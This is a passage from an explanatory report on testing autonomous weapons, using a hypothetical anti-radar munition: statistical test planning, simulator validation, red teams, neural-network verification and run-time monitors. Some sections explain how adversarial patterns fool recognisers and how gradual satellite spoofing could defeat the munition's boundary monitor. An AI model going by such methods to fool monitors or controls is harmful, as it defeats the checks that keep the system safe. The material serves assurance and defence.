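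The method can therefore require either more or less testing than the ordinary formula. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles without a fatality would support a claim that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The ordinary formula gives 275 million. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer needs 69 million, and one who is only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

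Evidence from one place can also lose much of its value in another. Suppose the cars have completed the 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to move to a second. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous, the cars need about 19 million more miles there without a failure. If the assessor is 80 per cent sure, the cars need about 170 million. This is more than the first city required, because the assessor's only basis for confidence in the cars' safety in the second city is its comparison with the first.

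The prior has to come from evidence that critics can examine. For the munition's hand-written abort software, that evidence might be a proof and a record of how often similar proofs turned out to be wrong, though Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone collects such records. Much less evidence exists for the camera recogniser. Bayesian methods therefore reduce the number of trials needed most for functions that engineers already understand well, and least for the recogniser, which largely decides what the munition attacks.

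Testers also need to record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that must decide when a self-driving car is in danger. If the monitor's log records only that it failed, an assessor cannot tell false alarms from missed dangers. The paper shows that even a deliberately cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A munition's log would create the same problem if it recorded both mistaken attacks and missed radars only as "failure".

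### Getting more from each trial

In a sequential test, testers look at the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the munition. Suppose they want at most about a 5 per cent chance of accepting a munition that fails 1 time in 100, and at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting one that fails 1 time in 1,000. A fixed-length test that meets both limits takes 628 flights and allows up to two failures. With a standard sequential test, they can accept the munition after 326 flights without a failure, and each failure adds about 255 flights to that number. On average, the sequential test takes roughly 410 flights for the good munition and 250 for the bad one, about 35 and 60 per cent fewer than the fixed-length test.

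The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how long a sequential test will run. According to *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter on such tests, it usually finishes sooner than a fixed test when the equipment is good, but can run longer in the worst case. This uncertainty is awkward for a programme that has to book a test range and order munitions years ahead. The test also relies on the same three assumptions as the zero-failure formula, and its stopping rule must not change partway through.

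Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials much further. Testers choose difficult situations more often than they will occur in use, then give those results less weight to correct for this. Suppose all the munition's wrong attacks happen when a crane stands beside a transmitter, and that this situation occurs on 1 launch in 100. To show an overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need only show that the munition fails less than 1 time in 10 in that situation. That takes 29 flights without a failure instead of 2,995.

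The reduction in flights depends entirely on what the testers know about the situation. If cranes stand beside transmitters on 1 launch in 10, the same 29 flights show only that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 100. The flights provide no evidence about failures in situations that nobody thought to test. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need complete priors, detailed data or validated models of the system's surroundings. Testers are most likely to be able to supply these for wind and navigation error, which they can measure, and much less likely to for an enemy's future decoys.

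Accelerated testing shortens each trial. Engineers often test hardware under extra heat or vibration so that parts wear out sooner, which works if they know how the extra stress relates to normal use. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no equivalent, because it fails when particular events combine rather than when some measurable stress gets too high.

Software that makes decisions infrequently can be tested faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to their extreme reliability target takes only about 16 days. A flight-control computer gains nothing from this approach because it already handles ten or more inputs a second. The munition's abort decision is better suited to it. At a tenth of a second each, 29,956 artificial flights up to the boundary would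 take about 50 minutes.

Those runs would leave the turn itself untested, and they would be only as good as the artificial inputs and the program that scores them. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue in their 2011 review that once inexpensive computing lets testers run enormous numbers of trials, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted, rather than whether there were enough trials.

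## Simulation and field trials

Simulated flights cost very little, but they are evidence about the real munition only to the extent that the simulation is realistic. Testers therefore usually start with recordings and simulations, then work up to trials with real munitions, ordinary crews and a mock enemy. Each step is more realistic than the one before but allows fewer repetitions.

### From recordings to a mock enemy

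Developers of the example munition would begin by playing back pictures and radio signals from earlier flights and counting how often the recognisers label them correctly. The count is misleading if the recognisers were trained on the same pictures or close copies of them. A camera may take 30 almost identical pictures a second, so if developers divide one flight's pictures at random between training and testing, nearly every test picture will have a close copy in the training set. They should instead set aside whole flights for testing, preferably from other sites.

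Even a fair count does not measure the consequences of a mistake. If the munition mistakenly turns towards a crane, the next recorded picture still shows the view from the original course. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module's performance may not correlate directly with how a system performs in operations.

In a pure simulation, the munition's software flies through a computed world, and each turn it makes changes the next image it receives. Testers can find out whether its functions work together over a whole flight, including in situations too dangerous to arrange for real. At 100 times real speed, one computer can complete 4,800 half-hour flights a day. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends running the weapon's actual software in the simulation where practical, but warns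 that some decision software works properly only at real speed. At that speed, the same computer could complete only 48 flights a day. A simulation also differs from the real world wherever its designers simplified something or did not know about it, a mismatch engineers call the "reality gap".

Next, engineers put the munition's own computer on a bench and connect it to the simulator. A signal generator feeds its receiver and a cable supplies the pictures, so the engineers can check whether the electronics keep up. If the recogniser takes a tenth of a second per picture, the munition moves about 3 metres between results. If the processor overheats and takes half a second, the munition moves about 17 metres, which is longer than most radar trucks.

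A simulation connected to real hardware has to run in real time. The US Missile Defense Agency has sometimes struggled to achieve this as its models have become more complex, according to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*. A bench test also leaves out vibration, wind and dirt on the lens. Testers can expose a new munition's software to some of these conditions by flying the software in another aircraft before risking the munition. The Department of Defense's examples of such aircraft range from a foam hobby aircraft to the X-62A VISTA, a modified fighter.

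Trials on a test range show whether a complete munition can get from launch to detonation in real air, but under controlled conditions, because staff choose the targets and keep other people away. DOT&E lists safety, security, cost and logistics as limits on live testing. Range size also limits tests of long-range weapons. The AARGM-ER, the longer-range successor to the AARGM, needs more space than most American ranges have. According to DOT&E, the Navy and Air Force have therefore fired it from one range at targets on another, with help from the civil aviation authority. Terminating a missile after its release protects people on the ground but ends data collection, and range safety staff did this in one of the 2025 firings.

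In operational trials, ordinary crews use the weapon while other soldiers play the enemy. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026), for example, reports that soldiers at Fort Bragg in August 2026 tested how unmanned systems could help troops breach obstacles. According to DOT&E, the conditions in operational tests "routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes". One likely reason is that a tired crew with two weeks of training makes mistakes that the designers know to avoid. Even so, the soldiers playing the enemy obey safety rules and have only the equipment their own side can supply. They also have far less reason than a real enemy to keep looking for a way to win.

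### How testers check a simulator

Testers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements. For the example munition, they might record the simulator's predictions for the turning distance, the navigation error and the share of radars found. They then fly the munition and decide whether the differences are small enough for the intended use. If they are, an authority can accredit the simulator, which means formally accepting it for that use.

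The simulator's prediction has to come before the physical test because engineers who already know the result can adjust the simulator's many settings until it reproduces that result. Such a match is little evidence that the simulator can predict anything else. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for rigorous statistical comparison of predictions with physical tests, and for continuous validation rather than a single check.

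A match over a few flights is also weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Suppose the simulator predicts that the munition will find 90 per cent of radars, and the munition finds 18 out of 20 on the range. A munition that finds only 80 per cent on average would do at least as well about 21 per cent of the time.

More flights of the same kind would not solve a different problem, which is that a simulator can be right in every tested condition and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose an enemy jams the satellite signals and the munition has to navigate by its motion sensors. If the sensors overstate acceleration by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is

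½ × 0.01 × t² metres.

But the simulator's designers made the error grow by a steady 18 metres a minute. Suppose also that range staff jam the signals for only one minute at a time, because longer jamming would interfere with passing aircraft.

| Time without satellite signals | Error in the simulator | Real error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 m | 18 m |
| 2 minutes | 36 m | 72 m |
| 5 minutes | 90 m | 450 m |
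| 10 minutes | 180 m | 1,800 m |

The one-minute tests all agree with the simulator. But after five minutes, a munition that starts to abort when it computes that it is 200 metres inside the boundary could already be 250 metres outside it. A single ten-minute test would reveal the error, which a hundred more one-minute tests would miss while making the testers more confident in a bad simulator. Testers should spend some of their few flights at the extremes of the operating envelope. In a January 2026 firing, the AARGM-ER navigated a difficult flight profile without GPS, according to The Aviationist. To judge how much that firing supports a simulator, an assessor would need to know how long the missile flew without GPS and how long it might have to do so in war.

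An engineer who knows the physics can spot the error in this example by reading the simulator's code. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how a learned recogniser will respond to a new scene. Simulated pictures may look convincing to people but lack some texture or reflection that the recogniser relies on. A better check is to photograph a real scene, build the same scene in the simulator, and compare the recogniser's scores on the two images.

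The AARGM-ER programme shows how validation can fall behind. In 2022 its plan for collecting data assumed that the existing model would correctly predict future tests, and DOT&E warned that the programme might need more tests if it did not. Two of the three firings in the 2025 financial year revealed problems, and DOT&E found that the Navy had made limited progress in validating its simulations. Some tests had produced little or no data, and engineers then had to change the software. When a weapon performs badly in trials, testers get less data for the simulator just when they most need to understand the weapon. DOT&E recommends more captive-carry flights, which would supply some of that data without using missiles.

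Some validation data can come only from unusual equipment. Since 2006 the US Navy has used a remotely controlled former destroyer to test ships' defences against missiles at close range, which would be too dangerous with a crew on board. It also uses the results to validate simulations of those defences. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found that the Navy has no clear plan for replacing the ageing ship's capabilities. Without a replacement, engineers would find it much harder to check the simulations against new kinds of missile.

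### When the world differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an example that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. An experimental program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but that it estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent.

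The sensor and the number of missiles changed as well as the viewing angle, though people sometimes tell the story as if only the angle had. The account doesn't show how much each change contributed. The 90 per cent was the program's own confidence, not its users' confidence in it. Simpson gave a rough figure and no number of trials, so the case is only an illustration.

The example is still worrying. The program made about 75 errors in 100 identifications, whereas one that is right 90 per cent of the time would make 10. Simpson attributed the errors to training on the wrong data. A rule that ignored low-confidence answers would probably have removed few of them, because the program assigned high confidence even to wrong answers. A recogniser trained only to choose between "radar", "truck" and "crane" has no label for unfamiliar objects, and it can give such an object a very high score as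 one of the three.

Armed forces are especially exposed to this problem because, as Defense One points out, they may have a great deal of satellite and drone imagery from overhead and very little from other angles. If the example munition's developers trained it mainly on overhead pictures, it would still have to recognise radars from the side while searching at low altitude, and then from a steadily changing angle during its dive. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic data, which are artificial pictures made from real ones. This can help, but the recogniser then depends on how realistic the artificial pictures are, so testers have to validate those as well.

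Developers can look for distribution shift before an attack by training a second program to distinguish the munition's test pictures from recent pictures of the search area. If the second program does no better than chance, the two sets are probably similar. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, the sets differ, though the difference may be harmless, such as a slight change in colour between cameras. Nobody has to label the objects in the recent pictures, which is a great advantage when they show enemy territory.

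Newer figures suggest that poor conditions still greatly reduce accuracy. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that the Maven targeting software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, so these numbers may well understate what current systems can do. But in 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged.

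Other recent reports are more encouraging. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a test in which a Swedish drone chose and hit a target using a map that a person had drawn. One success shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would work or what the drone would do with a wrong map. Matviyuk's figure is one manufacturer's estimate. A buyer would want an error rate for a current system in conditions that its developer did not choose, and neither report provides one.

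### An enemy who looks for the gaps

An enemy who discovers a weakness in a weapon will try to exploit it every time, whereas a weapon's poor performance in fog does not make fog more common. Suppose that only one disguise in 1,000 defeats the example munition. In 300 trials with randomly chosen disguises, testers have about a 26 per cent chance of encountering that disguise at least once. But if an enemy crew finds it and tells the others, the failure rate could rise from 0.1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent without any change in the munition.

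The enemy can look for such a weakness in several ways. Decoys draw attacks onto worthless objects, while camouflage hides the real ones. Jamming drowns out radio signals, and false signals can shift the munition's computed position. The attack rule requires both recognisers to indicate a radar, so an enemy has to deceive both to make the munition attack a decoy, but can protect a real radar by defeating only one, for instance by throwing a net over the truck. The rule therefore makes some wrong attacks less likely but also makes radars easier to hide.

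An even simpler defence is to turn off the transmitter. DOT&E describes this as a common technique of modern air defences, and the AARGM-ER counters it by switching to its own small radar for the final approach. The example munition has no such radar, so its radio recogniser would stop detecting the target. A range trial would not reveal this problem if every target transmitted continuously.

Physical adversarial patterns are designs printed or painted on an object to make a recogniser miss it or give it the wrong label. To people they may look like meaningless blotches. Researchers find them by making many small changes to a pattern and keeping those that move the recogniser's score in the desired direction. This is easiest with a copy of the recogniser, which an enemy might recover from a munition that failed to explode. A pattern made for one recogniser also sometimes works on another.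 Patterns tend to work less well as distance, light and viewing angle change, so an ordinary net may be a more dependable defence. Still, testers can learn very little from ordinary test pictures about whether a recogniser is vulnerable to these patterns.

A red team is a group that plays the enemy and tries to make the weapon fail. It can find weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. Suppose one disguise in 200 works. A red team that tries 30 has about a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, while 500 enemy crews who each try a different disguise have about a 92 per cent chance. The Department of Defense cautions that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not fully represent real threats.

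A red team's report is more useful if it records how much effort each success took. A commander can plan around a finding that four people with cheap netting defeated the camera on their second day, but can do little with the word "passed". It also helps to run the trial with a team that has a copy of the recogniser, to measure how bad the weakness could become, and again with a team that knows only what an enemy could observe, to see how soon an enemy might find it.

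Since 2021 DOT&E has warned that adversaries develop threats faster than missile defence testers can produce realistic targets and simulated missiles. It recommends exploring targets with adjustable characteristics, so that testers can quickly cover many variations instead of copying one known missile at a time. Testers of the example munition could similarly vary the size, shape and signal of a decoy in steps until the munition attacks it.

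### When a failed trial is good news

In June 2023 newspapers reported that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The simulation never took place, but *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) argues that if it had, the test would have been a success because it revealed a dangerous behaviour before deployment. Wood also argues that if every failure leads to calls for cancellation, developers will disclose fewer mistakes without making fewer.

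That argument is partly persuasive, but Wood himself adds that some failures are intolerable, especially when they persist in deployed systems. One of his examples also shows the limits of testing. In 2007 the computers of six F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the international date line. The aircraft got home and engineers soon fixed the fault, but earlier tests had missed it.

A failure in a trial is good news only if the trial was safe, somebody records what happened, and engineers find the cause and test the correction before crews depend on the weapon. The Navy's drone-boat trials of 2025 met some of these conditions but endangered people. In January 2026 the US Coast Guard issued findings on another accident, in which an autonomous vessel struck a rowing boat during a test with its collision avoidance disabled. The rowers had not volunteered for the trial. Because the function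 was off, the collision is evidence about the test's safeguards, not about how well collision avoidance works. Testers sometimes have good reason to disable a safety function, but they then need a substitute, such as closed waters or a lookout with a stop switch.

The AARGM-ER case is more encouraging, at least in part, because the Navy paused its firings to correct the problems. But DOT&E had too little data to assess, even preliminarily, whether the missile was effective, and nobody had yet demonstrated all its parts working together at the required range. TWZ's *Navy Still Pushing To Field New AARGM-ER Radar-Busting Missile This Year* (2026) reports that the Navy still aimed to field the missile in 2026. Faults that later operational tests would have revealed may therefore first appear in combat.

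Failures are also most useful when found early, while the design is still cheap to change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), a review for Congress, found that Pentagon policy often hinders this. GAO compared the rules for all kinds of weapons, not just autonomous ones, with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as the design changes, and seek users' opinions throughout. They also give testers a digital twin, a computer model of the product that engineers can update with data from the real one. The policies for the two types of programme that receive most of the funding largely omitted these practices.

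GAO then examined eight programmes and found no evidence that they had put the practices into effect. Officials in nearly half had not consulted testers while planning how to acquire the weapon. Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. During such a delay, the developer of a learned recogniser could train a new version before testers can examine the old one.

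GAO made 13 recommendations. The Department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, the rejected recommendation was that the Navy's test plans set out how to obtain continuing feedback from users. This refusal is strange, because operational trials with ordinary crews often reveal new faults. In November 2025, before GAO published its review, the Secretary of Defense ordered the Department to modernise its test facilities but also to reduce test oversight. GAO did not assess the effects of that order.

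GAO also supports part of Wood's argument. It calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because tests expose problems that usually start with optimistic plans, even though programmes often blame the testing for their delays. The Navy, for instance, plans to have more than half of its Columbia-class submarines under contract by the time it expects to finish the first operational tests. A serious fault found then would be far more expensive to correct than one found on a prototype.

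### Combat as a test

War exposes a weapon to conditions that no test range can fully reproduce, including real camouflage, heavy jamming and an enemy who adapts from week to week. The Missile Defense Agency studied how its systems performed in real events in the 2025 financial year, which included the 12-day war between Iran and Israel. DOT&E reports that the analysis was highly valuable, led to software improvements and identified features to add to the test programme.

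Ukraine's drone makers receive this kind of information constantly. Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets comes from a front line where both sides hide almost everything. He thinks the same technology is effective in large offensives against targets that are not camouflaged. A developer who tested only against vehicles in the open could easily have measured a much higher success rate and trusted it.

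Combat is a poor experiment because nobody controls the conditions and often nobody knows the result. Suppose a unit launches 100 munitions and receives video from 50, of which 40 hit their targets. The success rate appears to be 80 per cent. But if jamming cut off the video from the other 50 and also disrupted their navigation, perhaps only 10 of those hit their targets, which would make the true rate 50 per cent. A munition that flies past a well-hidden radar may leave no record of the miss.

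Testing in combat also puts different people at risk than testing on a range, where staff clear the area and someone can end the flight. Soldiers may die because a weapon they relied on did not work, and civilians near the target may die because it attacked the wrong thing. The civilians have not agreed to take part, and they gain nothing from the next software version. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian companies that spoke to Air Force Times said they reduce this danger by always having a human operator make the final decision to strike.

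That arrangement also makes combat a better test. A drone can record what its recogniser would have attacked while the operator decides independently, and engineers can compare the two afterwards. The operator's decisions are an imperfect standard for judging the recogniser, but the recogniser's mistakes in such a test kill nobody. For the comparison to be fair, operators would have to decide before they see the recogniser's choice, because otherwise they may simply follow it.

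Learning from combat also requires people to find out what each weapon hit. On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence to set the coordinates. The Tomahawk did not choose its own target, but an autonomous weapon can also be given an outdated search area. A trial on a test range would be unlikely to expose this fault, because the staff know what is at each location.

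Air Force Times, citing Politico, also reports that early in 2026 the US Defense Secretary cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. With so few people checking what its weapons hit, the command will probably miss many mistaken attacks, and engineers cannot add those failures to their tests if nobody reports them.

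## Mathematical proof and automatic run-time limits

Trials, simulations and combat all leave some situations untried. A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a defined set, including ones nobody has thought of. Engineers call this formal verification when they apply it to software. It suits several of the example munition's functions, but nobody can state mathematically what most needs proving about the camera recogniser. Engineers can also add a run-time monitor, a simple, separately checked component that overrides the main system when that system is about to cross a set limit.

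### A statement about every input

Most modern recognisers are neural networks. A typical network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers (its parameters), adds up the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats this through many layers. A tiny network with two inputs, a and b, might compute

y = 2 × max(0, a − b) + b

where max(0, a − b) is a − b, or zero if a − b is negative. Suppose that a always lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, and that y must never exceed 1.2. A tester who tries every combination in steps of 0.01 will run 441 tests and find no violation, but infinitely many values lie between the tested ones.

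Interval arithmetic covers all of them at once by working out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

- a − b lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
- Replacing negative values with zero changes nothing, and doubling gives 0.2 to 1.0.
- Adding b, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3, gives 0.3 to 1.3.

Interval arithmetic proves that y never exceeds 1.3, but not that it stays within the required limit of 1.2. It does stay within that limit, because a is always larger than b and the formula therefore simplifies to y = 2a − b, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.1. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats the two appearances of b as unrelated, and y could reach 1.3 only if b were 0.1 in one place and 0.3 in the other.

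One remedy is to split the range of b in two. If b lies between 0.1 and 0.2, the same steps give a range of 0.5 to 1.2 for y. If b lies between 0.2 and 0.3, they give 0.4 to 1.1. The two halves cover every allowed input, so y never exceeds 1.2. Another remedy is to carry formulas such as 2a − b through the network instead of ranges. The best current tools combine both remedies.

Splitting requires much more computation in large networks. Each max has two cases, so a network with 300 of them could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. If a tool runs out of time, it has not shown whether the network is safe.

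### From aircraft collision avoidance to pictures

The first well-known proofs about a realistic network concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its original design looked up each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement, and together these needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

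The method in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) splits a max into its two cases only when it has to, and splitting about a tenth of them was often enough. Katz and colleagues proved two properties for 42 of the networks, both stating that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in defined situations with another aircraft straight ahead. The proofs took about 11 hours of computing. Engineers had previously tested collision-avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of encounters can rule out a fault between the tested points.

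One property that failed required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, so the requirement was wrong. Another failure was a real disagreement with the original table, which simulations had also revealed and which the developers planned to correct by retraining. All these results concern only the advice. Showing that aircraft which follow it will not collide also requires a proof about how the aircraft move.

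Tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. In 2017, checking a single property took four and a half days across 41 networks, and the tool ran out of time on four more networks. The competition has also grown, from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to 13 tools in 2026. The table gives the winning tool's results on some of the 2026 problems. A counterexample is an allowed input that breaks the property.

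| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | The ten properties from 2017 | 139 proved, 47 counterexamples |
| VGG-16, a picture classifier | 138 million | Same label after slight changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 proved |
| Indoor-object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 proved, 6 counterexamples, 1 unsettled |
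| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small changes to every pixel | 0 proved, 36 counterexamples, 9 unsettled |

The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller than VGG-16, yet no tool proved any property of them. In most cases this is because the property is false, since a small change to the picture does change the label. Whether a proof succeeds therefore depends on how large a change the property allows and how well the network resists it, as well as on the network's size.

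Developers can train networks so that their behaviour is easier to prove, but this makes them less accurate. In one set of tests that Ladner and colleagues describe, a network trained to withstand changes of just under 1 per cent of the brightness range labelled 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly. A verification tool could prove that 66 per cent of the photographs would keep their correct label under any such change. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of about 3 per cent, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. A buyer who insisted on the stronger guarantee could get a recogniser that makes many more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

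The tools can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The second-placed tool gave none, although two researchers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. These counts may be too low, because the organisers usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. They eventually want every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check. The authority approving a weapon could then rely on a small checking program instead of a large, complicated verifier.

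Verification tools often treat numbers as exact, but real computers round them, and a result close to the limit can differ from one computer to another. A proof about the munition's software should therefore cover the arithmetic of the chip the munition will carry, or leave enough margin for rounding differences.

### Why nobody can prove "this is a radar vehicle"

An ACAS Xu property is easy to write because the inputs are physical quantities. "The other aircraft is closer than this distance and approaching from the left" becomes a few inequalities. The input to VGG-16 is a picture made of 150,528 colour values, and no single value represents a radar. To state that the recogniser accepts only radar vehicles, somebody would have to specify which combinations of values show one, from every angle, in every light and under every kind of camouflage net. That specification would itself be a hand-written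 recogniser, so a learned one would be unnecessary.

Researchers instead prove robustness, meaning that the label stays the same when a given picture changes slightly. The proof assumes that the original label was right. A useless network that answers "radar" to every picture would be provably robust. Even for a good network, the proof covers only the selected pictures and slight variations of them.

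Those neighbours can be extremely close. In the indoor-object problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a 4,000th of a degree. The example munition flies a hundredth of a millimetre in about a third of a microsecond. Engineers would need billions of overlapping proofs to cover one search flight this way, and they would need the pictures before the flight.

A cleverer approach puts a second network in front of the recogniser to generate its pictures. In another of the competition's problems, the generator makes a picture from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A tool can then try to prove that the recogniser estimates the distance correctly for every setting within a small range. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. Replacing a question about pixels with one about five understandable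 numbers is real progress, but the result covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Engineers would still have to validate the generator against real scenes, like any other simulator, and its settings would not cover an enemy's new camouflage net.

Robustness proofs still have some use for the munition because they can rule out attacks that change every pixel by an invisibly small amount. But an enemy who can paint the truck or throw a net over it has no reason to keep the changes that small.

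### Monitors that take over

A run-time monitor doesn't require anyone to understand how the main system works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe the usual arrangement in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A complex main controller proposes an action, such as a turn, and a monitor checks whether the action would keep the aircraft within its limits. If it would, the action goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, a switch gives control to a simple backup controller, which performs a manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance.

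The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. It has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore keep the car out of every situation in which it could not stop in time, which is a stricter limit than not touching the wall.

The backup also has to end in a safe state. A car can stop, and an ordinary aircraft can circle until someone takes over, but the example munition has limited endurance and a warhead, so its backup has to be a full abort. Once the backup has started, it should stay in control. Otherwise the main software could regain control a few metres back from the boundary, fly at it again, and repeat this until something went wrong.

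Monitors can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might cross the edge of its permitted area while climbing away from the ground. The munition could have the opposite problem late in a dive, when it could lose more height in a steep turn away from the boundary than it has left. Engineers can check each monitor separately, but they also have to check the rule for choosing between them.

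### The boundary limit, worked through

Suppose that in a dive with the wind behind it, the munition can reach 50 metres a second over the ground and may need up to 200 metres to turn away. The monitor checks the distance to the boundary every 0.1 seconds, and the computed position may be wrong by up to 30 metres. The margin has to cover all three:

50 × 0.1 + 200 + 30 = 235 metres.

If the computed distance to the boundary is at least 235 metres, the true distance is at least 205 metres. By the next check, the munition can have come at most 5 metres closer, leaving at least 200 metres, and the turn needs no more than that. This proves that the munition stays inside the square, whatever the recognisers or the search software command. The backup must turn towards the middle of the square, because near a corner, turning the other way could take the munition across the adjacent side. The margin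 puts about 9 per cent of the square off limits.

This guarantee depends on accurate numbers. The 200-metre figure must come from flight tests at full speed in the strongest permitted wind, and it holds only if the control surfaces work. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on a model is invalid when the real system departs significantly from it.

The 30-metre position error is the weakest assumption because an enemy can increase it. If false satellite signals shift the computed position by 500 metres, as in the earlier examples, the munition is already 265 metres outside the square when the monitor calculates that 235 metres remain. With the ordinary position error and the turn added, it could get as far as 500 metres outside and reach the village, even though the monitor, switch and backup all worked as the engineers had proved they would.

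Widening the margin to absorb the shift would again put about a quarter of the square off limits, and the enemy might manage a larger shift. The monitor could also compare the satellite position with the motion sensors, which would expose a sudden shift of 500 metres. But the sensors' error grows to 1,800 metres in ten minutes, so an enemy who moved the false position gradually over that time could hide the shift within that error. Better motion sensors or a camera that recognises landmarks would reduce this danger, but the sensors would make the munition more expensive and the camera would add another learned function to verify.

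The 30-minute limit is much safer. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 50 parts per million drifts by less than a tenth of a second in half an hour, and an enemy cannot easily interfere with it unless the designers let satellite signals reset it.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence that monitors work in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on American F-16 fighters. Here the main controller is a human pilot. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

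In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to DefenceTalk, 34 F-16s flew into the ground between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. The system entered service in 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. A count of saves can't confirm that percentage because it leaves out the crashes the system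 failed to prevent, but a dozen recovered aircraft are much stronger evidence than any simulation.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In 1995 engineers therefore had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

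The example munition has no pilot to take over if its monitor stops working. Auto GCAS depends on satellite positioning and the terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and its requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a system that supports it has failed. That is sensible with a pilot in the cockpit. But if the munition's monitor switched off whenever its position looked doubtful, nothing would limit the munition. The munition should abort instead, even though an enemy could then easily defeat it by jamming the satellite signals.

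### Machine learning on the X-62A

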